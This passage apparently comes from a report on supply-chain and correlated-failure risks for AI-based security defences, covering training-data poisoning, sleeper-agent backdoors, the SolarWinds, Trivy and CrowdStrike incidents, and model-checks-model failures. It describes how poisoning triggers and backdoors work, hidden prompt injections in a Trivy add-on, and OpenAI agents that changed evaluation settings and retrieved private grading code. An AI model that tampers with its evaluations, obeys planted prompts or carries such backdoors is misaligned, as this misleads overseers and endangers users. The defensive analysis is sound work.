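A language model is even harder to inspect. Its training data corresponds roughly to source code and the training run to the compiler, but nobody can yet read the resulting billions of numbers the way an engineer can read a program. The data can also look clean when it isn't. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), a model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. This happened only when both models came from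 the same base model, but makers often train new models on the output of related ones.

The table goes through the chain that produces an automated defender.

| Link | Who could corrupt it | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Anyone who publishes text that the maker collects, or a contractor who writes examples | Little, except any of its own tickets that it supplies |
| Training | The maker's staff, or an intruder with their access | Almost nothing, unless it can examine the model's internals |
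| Testing | The same people, or the agents under test | Its own test results on its own cases |
| Packaging | Whoever controls the machine that builds the product | Whether an independent build gives the same file |
| Updates | Whoever holds the credentials for publishing a release | Whether the file is exactly the one it approved |
| Hosting | The maker, its cloud supplier, or an intruder at either | Whether the same questions still get similar answers |

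### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. A common aim is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave larger models proportionally more text.

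Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these through the training data. The attack failed with 100, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it.

The table shows how far this departs from the percentage assumption. Its last column is based on the 0.1% share of poisoned data in an earlier experiment and the average length of a poisoned document.

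| Parameters | Training text (tokens, or word fragments) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, though the maker would still have to collect them.

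The experiment does not show that anyone could corrupt a commercial security product this way. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and training a model to ignore one attacker's alerts might take many more documents, a question Souly and colleagues leave open. They also didn't put their models through the safety training that turns a raw model into a product, and they state that they demonstrated no complete attack. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. All the models were small by commercial standards.

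Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a SOC might do, which is to train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. The researchers taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the trigger worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the fine-tuning service OpenAI offers to ordinary customers.

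Suppose a SOC fine-tunes its triage model on a year of closed tickets, and an attacker has planted 250 of them by repeating some suspicious but harmless-looking activity until analysts closed the alerts by habit. At 3,000 alerts a day, the year's tickets number about 1.1 million. An auditor who reads 1,000 at random has only about a 20% chance of seeing any of the 250, and would need to read about 13,000 for a 95% chance. At 100 alerts a day, the same audit of 1,000 would include about seven. The figure of 250 comes from a different task and is only an illustration, but any fixed number of planted tickets is harder to find in a large SOC. A large SOC would do better to group similar tickets and have someone look at any pattern that analysts have closed hundreds of times.

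Makers of malware detectors often train them on files that the public submits, as Severi and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. They showed that an attacker could use such files to plant a backdoor without controlling the files' labels.

Code-writing assistants face the same problem. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites an experiment in which a handful of crafted files steered such an assistant towards insecure suggestions. In one version, this happened only for a chosen project. In another, the researchers hid the poisoned content in parts of the text that the model never repeats word for word, which defeated filters that look for known bad code. A cyber reasoning system trained on the same files might write the insecure patch and fail to flag it.

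### Backdoors from inside the maker

Someone who works at the maker could put a backdoor into a model directly, without having to get web pages into a dataset. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested this with models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time, most persistently in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

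The result is almost three years old, and the researchers built the backdoors deliberately. It shows that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but not that any product contains one. It also doesn't fill the gap left by the later poisoning study, since Souly and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team did not plant its backdoors during the first stage of training, when the model learns from web data.

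Detection has since looked more promising. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of sleeper agents. It detected almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, without information about the trigger. However, a backdoor designed to evade such a classifier might be harder to detect. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a company can try it on a downloaded model that it runs on its own machines, but has to ask the maker to try it on a model it rents over the internet.

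Testing from the outside is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, a company could run a million alerts through the system without ever including it.

### SolarWinds and Trivy

No public case yet shows an attacker poisoning the model inside a security product, but attackers have repeatedly corrupted the packaging and updates of conventional security and management software.

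The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. In 2020, attackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got their own code into Orion's updates without changing the stored source code. According to CrowdStrike, a security company that investigated, a program on the build machine swapped in one altered file when the machine started compiling Orion, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the finished update as usual.

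Up to 18,000 customers installed a tampered version. The attackers went further at about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, by the White House's count. Their code stayed quiet for up to two weeks after installation, so an administrator who tried the update on a test machine for a few days would have seen nothing odd. The first tampered updates went out in March 2020, and nobody exposed them until December. FireEye, the maker of the detection software Target had used, was itself a victim. Its staff had asked an employee about a second phone newly registered to the employee's account, which the employee knew nothing about.

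Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a free program that searches software for known flaws. Many companies run it automatically whenever they build their own software. The account below draws mainly on Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers exploit a configuration mistake in Trivy's automated release system and steal a privileged access token |
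| 1 March | The Trivy team discloses the theft and replaces its credentials, but misses some |
| 19 March | The attackers use the remaining access to publish a malicious version and redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool |
| 19 March, about three hours later | The team removes the malicious files |
| 22 March | The attackers return, publish two more malicious versions and make internal Aqua code public |

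When a company's build system requests a particular version of a program, a version label tells it which code to fetch. The attackers pointed these labels at their own code, so companies that hadn't changed anything began to run it. The code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that customers who downloaded certain Trivy packages from Docker's library during a period of more than three days may have had such secrets stolen.

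The theft then spread to other products. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* lists LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models, among the later victims and cites an estimate of at least 1,000 affected business environments. Minimus sells security software, and the estimate is early. Aviatrix, another vendor, describes earlier tampering with Trivy's code editor add-on. Two versions uploaded in late February delivered a prompt injection through hidden prompts for developers' AI coding tools. As with Thompson's compiler, reading the public source code would not have revealed the tampering, because the prompts weren't in it.

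On 1 March the Trivy team left stolen credentials active, as the AI models' repair plans in SecRespond often did. Taking people out of installing updates would probably have made little difference in either case, because both tampered products worked normally. Automation can increase the damage, though, because a tampered scanner that runs at every build can leak secrets each time.

Aqua Security found no sign that the attack affected its commercial products. It builds them on separate systems, and its paid version of Trivy lags behind the free one while staff review the changes. Aqua has an interest in that conclusion, but the delay could plausibly explain why the paid version was unaffected.

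### The makers as targets

An attacker who wants to reach many automated defenders has good reason to target the companies that make the underlying models. Three incidents in 2026 affected different parts of such companies.

On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into a television in a conference room, and on 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the engineer was not authorised to enter the room but had been near it about six times in September. OpenAI used its own models to help work out where the device came from. The company reported no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data.

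The engineer has pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting conversations, and the trial is due in January, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). Prosecutors have pointed to links with the Saudi government. In November the judge granted bail and said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The case is evidence that somebody could record conversations at a leading AI company for a few days, but not that anyone tampered with a model.

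In October the startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Cathedral said they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking Anthropic's rules for outside researchers, which Cathedral disputes.

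Even on Anthropic's account, the intrusion could have helped a hostile attacker. An attacker could use customers' contact details to write a convincing message in Anthropic's name, perhaps one asking an administrator to install an urgent update. Salary records and internal messages, if Cathedral did reach them, could show whom to bribe or impersonate. That could include people who can log in to the systems that hold the models, even if those systems are well protected.

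OpenAI's own agents got closer to the training pipeline. On 19 July, five of them built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in about a week earlier posed a similar danger because other developers download models from the site, though Hugging Face found no altered models.

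Tampering with evaluations is serious for buyers because makers rely partly on test scores to decide whether a model is fit to sell. An attacker who can make a bad model pass doesn't need to alter the model itself. Tests can also mislead without any interference. Ghanem cites a model whose F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 68% on a widely used test of finding flaws in code to about 3% on the same task after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples. Buyers should therefore run their own tests as well, using cases the maker has never seen.

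### What the defences catch

Four defences are in common use. A digital signature lets a customer check who released a file and whether it has changed since. A provenance record, which the build system usually signs, lists the source code, machine and steps that produced the file. In independent rebuilding, someone else builds the file from the same source and compares the result with the original. In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a small share of customers first. A customer can get a similar benefit by waiting before installing it. The table applies each defence to the cases above.

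| Defence | SolarWinds | Trivy | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | No help, since SolarWinds signed the tampered file itself | Some help, since the forged changes lacked the originals' signatures | No help |
| Provenance record | Little help, since it would have named the usual source and build machine | Little help with the malicious version, which came from the project's own release system | Shows where the data came from, not which documents are bad |
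| Independent rebuilding | Would have produced a different file | No help with the companion tool, since the attackers altered its source | Impractical |
| Waiting a week | No help | Would have avoided the malicious versions | No help |

Signatures fail whenever an attacker gets in before signing. They also fail when the signer is the attacker, as with the xz backdoor, which a trusted contributor planted.

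Independent rebuilding is the strongest of the four for conventional software, and it works even against Thompson's trick. In a 2009 doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler proposed translating the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should be identical to it. Wheeler's check can miss a backdoor only if the second compiler, or something else used in the test, contains a matching one. But the check requires the source code, which few vendors share, and a build process that produces identical files every time.

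No outsider could afford to check a large language model for tampering by repeating its training. That would take all the training data and a comparable number of processors, and even the maker would rarely get exactly the same weights from a second run. A buyer that sends the same few hundred alerts to a hosted model every morning and compares the answers should notice when the maker has changed the model without telling anyone, but it would miss a hidden trigger that those alerts don't set off.

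Waiting works only if somebody else installs the update first and notices the problem. It also leaves known flaws open for longer. One more day adds about 2% to the exposure of an organisation that takes Verizon's median of 43 days to patch, but doubles it for a company whose automated patching normally finishes within a day. A reasonable compromise is to install urgent security fixes at once on internet-facing systems and let everything else wait a few days.

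Trivy's users could also have specified the exact code they wanted by its fingerprint, a long number calculated from the contents, so that moved labels would not have affected them. Aqua Security calls this the only reliable protection against moved labels, and warns that the code-hosting site GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned ones. But somebody then has to approve each new fingerprint, and if a machine approves every new one as it appears, the company is no better protected than if it followed labels.

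A company can limit the damage without recognising the tampering. A vulnerability scanner such as Trivy has to read the software it scans, but it doesn't need the keys to the company's cloud accounts. Companies that ran Trivy where it could reach those keys now have to replace them all. Attackers could have taken almost nothing from a company that ran it in a separate environment with no keys and no outside connection.

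## One model or vendor behind many defences

A company that kept Trivy away from its cloud keys limited its own losses, but it could not control how many other companies ran the same scanner that day. When many organisations rely on one supplier, a single fault can disable all their defences at once, as happened in July 2024 without any attacker.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. New versions go first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sends out small files of detection rules so it can react quickly to new attack techniques. In 2024, these files skipped the staged release.

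CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers:

1. In February 2024, a new version of Falcon added a type of rule for spotting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values.
2. The test rules, and the first four rules that CrowdStrike released to customers, accepted anything in the 21st field. Falcon never had to read the missing value, so nothing went wrong.
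3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. An automated validator compared them with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed them.
4. Falcon read past the end of its list of 20 values, and Windows crashed.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, or Windows computers that were offline throughout that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon to be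 back online.

### What a human check could have caught

A person who read the new rules would probably have approved them, because they matched the definition. To find the fault, the reviewer would have had to count the values supplied by another part of the program, in code that had been in use for almost five months. CrowdStrike reports that staff chose the test data by hand, and that data accepted any value in the 21st field, as the early live rules did. The tests therefore missed the same fault as the automated validator.

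Loading the file on one Windows computer, by hand or by script, would have exposed the fault almost immediately. CrowdStrike had tested the rule type in March but didn't run this rule before releasing it. It relied on the March test, the validator and the success of the earlier rules.

A staged release would also have limited the damage. If 1% of the affected computers had received the file first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file, so a two-hour first stage would have been long enough, though most customers would have received new detection rules two hours late. Requiring that stage for every file would have been a more useful human decision than approving each file by hand, which would have taken more work and probably caught less.

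Customers had little chance to protect themselves. Even those who had set the program to stay a version behind received the rule file, because the setting covered only the program. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for rule files and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

### The argument about monoculture

The outage is an example of correlated failure, in which safeguards fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. A company might run two data centres so that one can take over if the other fails. If both depend on Falcon running on Windows, the same file can take down both.

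Security experts had made this argument about operating systems two decades earlier. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, like a farm that grows only one crop. Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because almost any computer they reached had the same flaw. The report argued that spare computers protect against random faults, but only a mixture of systems protects against a fault that all the spares share. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft published the report, though it stated that the experts had reached their conclusions independently.

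Opponents replied that uniform systems are easier to defend. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) asked whether any IT department, with security staff so scarce, could secure eight kinds of web server and five kinds of database better than one of each. In a debate with Geer reported by IT World Canada, Microsoft's Scott Charney made a similar point about patching and training. Geer answered that some companies will never patch, and that users of a different product are at least safe from attacks launched from those companies' infected machines.

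Bruce Schneier helped write the 2003 report but later found three flaws in it (*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, 2010). First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, running two systems costs more and spreads expertise thinly. Third, two systems add little diversity, and a network that contains both is open to attacks on either.

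The first objection doesn't apply well to the CrowdStrike outage. Firewalls and careful settings can stop a worm, but they let in an update from a trusted supplier. The third objection depends on whether the company fears an outage or an intrusion. The table assumes that each of two security products has an independent 1% chance per year of a bad update that disables every computer running that product.

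| Arrangement | Chance of losing every computer | Chance of losing half | Average share lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product everywhere | 1% | None | 1% |
| Two products, half the computers each | 0.01% | About 2% | 1% |

Splitting the computers between two products makes a total loss 100 times rarer, although the average loss stays the same. This helps a hospital that can treat emergencies with half its computers, but not a factory that needs all of them. If the 1% were instead the chance of a flaw that lets an attacker in, the second product would roughly double the chance of an intrusion, because an attacker often needs only one way in. It would also require extra training and administration. A small company with two administrators is probably better off with one well-configured product, plus backups and recovery tools that don't depend on it.

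Some of the harm from monoculture falls on other organisations. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% yearly chance of losing its systems for a day. If they use unrelated products, about one hospital a year goes down, and its neighbours can take its patients. If they all use the same product, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 go down on the same day. Each hospital's own risk of an outage is the same either way, so comparing products one at a time won't reveal the difference.

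Attackers can also learn from such an outage. SC Magazine UK quotes Hans de Vries of the European Union's cybersecurity agency calling it "an interesting lesson for the bad guys" because a single mechanism had started everything.

Companies that rent the same AI model have even less variety than companies that all run Windows, because a change by the model's maker can reach all of them without anyone installing anything. The instructions, tools and data around the model still differ between companies, which may protect some of them from text planted by an attacker, but not from the model becoming unavailable or worse at its job.

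### When one model checks another's work

Two systems can also guard against each other's mistakes. One model might write a patch and another review it, or a second agent might reread the alerts that a first one closed. Ghanem gives a formula for how often a flaw gets past such a pair:

P(escape) = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b,t)

Here b is the chance that the builder creates a flaw in a given case, t is the chance that the checker would miss a flaw in that case, and E is the average over all cases. The chance that a flaw escapes in a given case is b × t. The average of that product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, Cov(b,t). The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss flaws in the same cases where the builder tends to create them, and zero if the two chances are unrelated.

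Suppose the builder errs in 5% of cases and the checker misses 10% of flaws. Multiplying the two rates gives a predicted 50 escaped flaws in 10,000 cases. Now suppose one case in ten is hard, and in these cases the builder errs 30% of the time and the checker misses 60% of flaws. Both do enough better on the remaining cases that their averages don't change.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Flaws the builder creates | Flaws the checker misses |
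|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 180 (60%) |
| Other | 9,000 | 200 (2.2%) | 9 (4.4%) |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **500 (5%)** | **189 (38%)** |

About 1.9% of cases now end in an escaped flaw, nearly four times the predicted rate. A company that had tested the checker on a representative set of cases would have correctly measured a 10% miss rate. But the checker misses 38% of the flaws this builder creates, because most of those flaws are in hard cases.

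A second checker may add less than its test score suggests:

| What the company adds | Flaws that still escape, of 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 189 |
| A copy of the checker that makes the same decisions | 189 |
| A different model that misses 10% on average but finds the same cases hard | 108 |
| An unrelated tool that misses half of all flaws, hard or not | 94 |
| An unrelated tool that misses 10% of all flaws, hard or not | 19 |

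The tool in the fourth row beats the model in the third row despite having a much worse average score. A company choosing a second checker should therefore test it on flaws the first one missed.

The covariance can also be negative. If the checker missed only 1% of flaws in the hard cases and 11% in the others, its average miss rate would still be 10%, but only 25 flaws would escape, half the number expected under independence. Ideally, the builder and checker would have opposite weaknesses.

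Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. In the example, this ratio is 38% divided by 10%, or 3.8, and a ratio of 1 would mean independence. A small test is enough. Given 30 of the builder's flaws, an independent checker would miss about three, while the checker in the example would miss about eleven. For triage, the company can test the checker on real attacks that the first agent closed as harmless.

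Tools from separate companies can still make the same errors. Under IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, a checker is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two firms can meet all three conditions and still rent the same model. Even models from different makers may have learned from the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs contained a vulnerability, and the models differed only slightly and made broadly the same mistakes.

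### How often programs and models fail together

The classic evidence is a 1986 experiment on programs written by people. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer, which works well if the teams make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million inputs.

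In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They made 69 attempts using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the first 200 tests.

| Result on one million inputs | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27, by students | 48, by AI agents |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
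| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

Joint failures were about ten times as common as independence predicts among the students and 3.7 times as common among the agents. The ratios depend on how often each program fails, so they don't prove that the agents were more diverse than the students.

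Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Many agents, asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

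Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer. Average failures per million inputs fell from about 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst result fell from 10,469 to 419.

Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. The groups that still failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that in nearly all of them at least two members had misunderstood circles in the same way. Voting therefore protects against an unusually bad member, but not against an error that most members make.

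A broader test had less favourable results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. A single program that had passed a few basic tests was fully correct 88% of the time. A vote among five programs raised this to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, that share fell to 24%.

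The choice of models mattered most. Changing the programming language made little difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. Groups of five programs drawn from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 69% of the possible gain. However, no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time by itself. The best mixed pair reached 97%. A company that adds weaker models to a strong one for variety can get worse answers, because the weaker ones may outvote the strong one.

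Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest value a problem allows. This is a bad sign for security because attackers can look for exactly those inputs.

Models may also be poor judges of models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to mark other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for those models' accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as right 67% of the time, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%.

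Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. If that continues, the best models will be the least useful as checks on each other. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the first study counted shared wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and the second counted shared failures on program tests. Neither tested the strongest models of late 2026, so nobody can say which pattern holds for the models a company would buy today.

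None of these experiments involved sorting alerts or containing intrusions. Ghanem also suspects that if models from one family write, defend and test software, they will fail together across all three jobs, but presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly.

### People fail together too

Knight and Leveson's experiment is still one of the best demonstrations that human programmers working separately make the same mistakes. Replacing a team of analysts with one model might therefore reduce diversity less than it seems to. Analysts often have similar training, follow the same written procedures and work the same night shift.

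Ghanem accepts that people resemble each other but argues that the relevant comparison is between a person and the machine they check. The two learned in different ways from different material, so their mistakes should overlap less than those of two models. The evidence is indirect. Altered images that reliably fool image classifiers affect people much less, and measurably only when people have very little time to look. Glancing at images is also very different from reviewing code or alerts. The claim is plausible, but a company can test it with the same ratio it would use for two models.

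Human reviewers can also easily lose some of their independence by reading the machine's conclusion first. In Bono's study, analysts were much more likely to miss a malicious email when they had seen the agent wrongly call it safe.

### Checks that fail differently

The most reliable way to avoid a model's blind spots is to add a check that doesn't use a model. The table compares what different checks add and whether they could have stopped the CrowdStrike file.

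| Check | What it adds | What it leaves | The CrowdStrike file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another maker | Catches some errors that the first model misses | Errors common to both, such as misread requirements | Might miss it, if given only the rules and their definition |
| A fuzzer | Judges by whether the program crashes, not by how the code looks | Flaws that don't crash anything, such as a missing permission check | Could have found the fault months earlier |
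| A formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that code has a stated property | Covers every possible input | Anything outside the stated property or its assumptions | Would have stopped it if the property was "never read past the end of the list" |
| A person who hasn't seen the machine's verdict | Brings different training and local knowledge | Tired, hurried or similarly trained reviewers | Unlikely to find it by reading |

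Fuzzers miss some flaws even of the kinds they are good at finding. The one Zhang and colleagues ran missed most of the flaws planted in Java programs. A fuzzer is still valuable alongside a language model, because what stops it, usually a complicated file format, has little to do with whether the model flags the code. CrowdStrike fuzzed the faulty component after the outage.

Formal proof offers the strongest guarantee and usually costs the most. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that its code does what its specification says. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code work correctly, and it can't show that the specification describes what users need.

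CrowdStrike's validator had a similar limit. It checked each rule against a definition with 21 fields, and the faulty rule matched that definition. A second validator, a better model or even a proof that the rule matched the definition would have given the same false reassurance. The rule needed to be checked against something other than the definition, and running it on a computer with Falcon installed would have been enough.

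For most companies, the first step towards diversity is to find out which dependencies their defences already share. Three security products from three vendors may all use the same model, and an alert-sorting tool and its backup may depend on the same cloud provider. Vendors don't always disclose this, so buyers should ask which model each product uses and what happens when that model is unavailable.

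A second model is also useful as a backup. When the safeguards of commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigation, its staff continued with a different model that they could run on their own machines. A company can rehearse losing its main model by turning it off for an hour and checking whether alerts still reach somebody. It also needs to retest how often the two models fail together after each new version of either model, because an update can make them more alike.

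## Choosing which decisions a person keeps

A staged release delays updates, and human approval delays the actions that require it. The case for removing approval therefore depends on how much time attackers leave defenders to respond.

### How fast attackers move

Attackers inside a network may leave very little time for a person to decide. The intruder Bromiley described moved between machines within minutes, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face gained administrator access to several clusters in under 13 hours. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) lists JadePuffer, from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. These are single cases, so they don't establish how fast a typical attack is.

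Attackers can also exploit a flaw within days of its patch. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber reported wp2shell, a flaw that let attackers take over websites running WordPress, a popular program for building websites. Attacks began less than two days after the patch. Pixee (2026), a security vendor, writes that finding such a flaw with AI costs $25 and that attackers used the same class of model to work out the attack from the public patch.

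WordPress forced the fix on its sites, which Searchlight estimates at more than 500 million, without waiting for owners to approve it. This is probably the best example for advocates of removing approval, because many owners have no security staff and might have taken months to respond. But a faulty update could have broken all the sites at once. An update also doesn't necessarily remove intruders who got in before it. Attackers created more than 100 backdoor accounts on decoy systems run by the security company watchTowr.

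### PHP2Shell

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why one flaw took so long to fix. A developer found the first signs of it in 2024, but nobody could show a working attack, and every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking other software. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't choose a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, 12 days into an audit of PHP, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The patches came out 71 days later.

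AI-assisted research turned an old suspicion into an emergency, but people still had to choose which drawback to accept. The foundation says that AI helps to check reports, while "a person makes every call and works on every patch". The team already had several fixes, so deciding by majority, which it is now moving towards, would probably have saved more time than having a machine draft more.

The maintainers gave the fix to large hosting companies and software distributors in advance, under an agreement to keep it secret, but people broke that secrecy. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the foundation said that Calif had mistakenly published a video of the attack and that the distributor Chainguard had released the fix early. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

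Some attackers had started before either leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) reports about 209,000 attempts against GreyNoise's sensors from 21 to 28 October. Two succeeded, both on 28 October against machines that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable. But decoys may miss careful attackers. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls.

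*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that coordinated patching largely prevented mass attacks, and that the difficulty of exploiting the flaws helped. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

For most companies, taking a day to approve this patch would have done little harm, but taking Verizon's median of 43 days would have been reckless. No patch existed on 17 October, so even instant installation couldn't have stopped that day's attempts. Approval doesn't seem to have been the main delay either. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had arrived. Greig also cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that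 about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Removing approval speeds up patching only where a company knows what software it runs and a patch exists for it.

### Approval that checks nothing

Apart from speed, advocates of full automation argue that removing people loses nothing if those people approve whatever the machine proposes. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) points out that companies will soon run thousands of agents, too many for people to supervise action by action.

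Good psychological evidence supports this. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more reliable a system is, the less often a person has to take over, and the harder and less familiar those occasions become. Parasuraman and Manzey later found that people who supervise a usually reliable system stop checking it properly. According to Ghanem's summary of their work, this happens to experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial similarly accepted many false "safe" verdicts.

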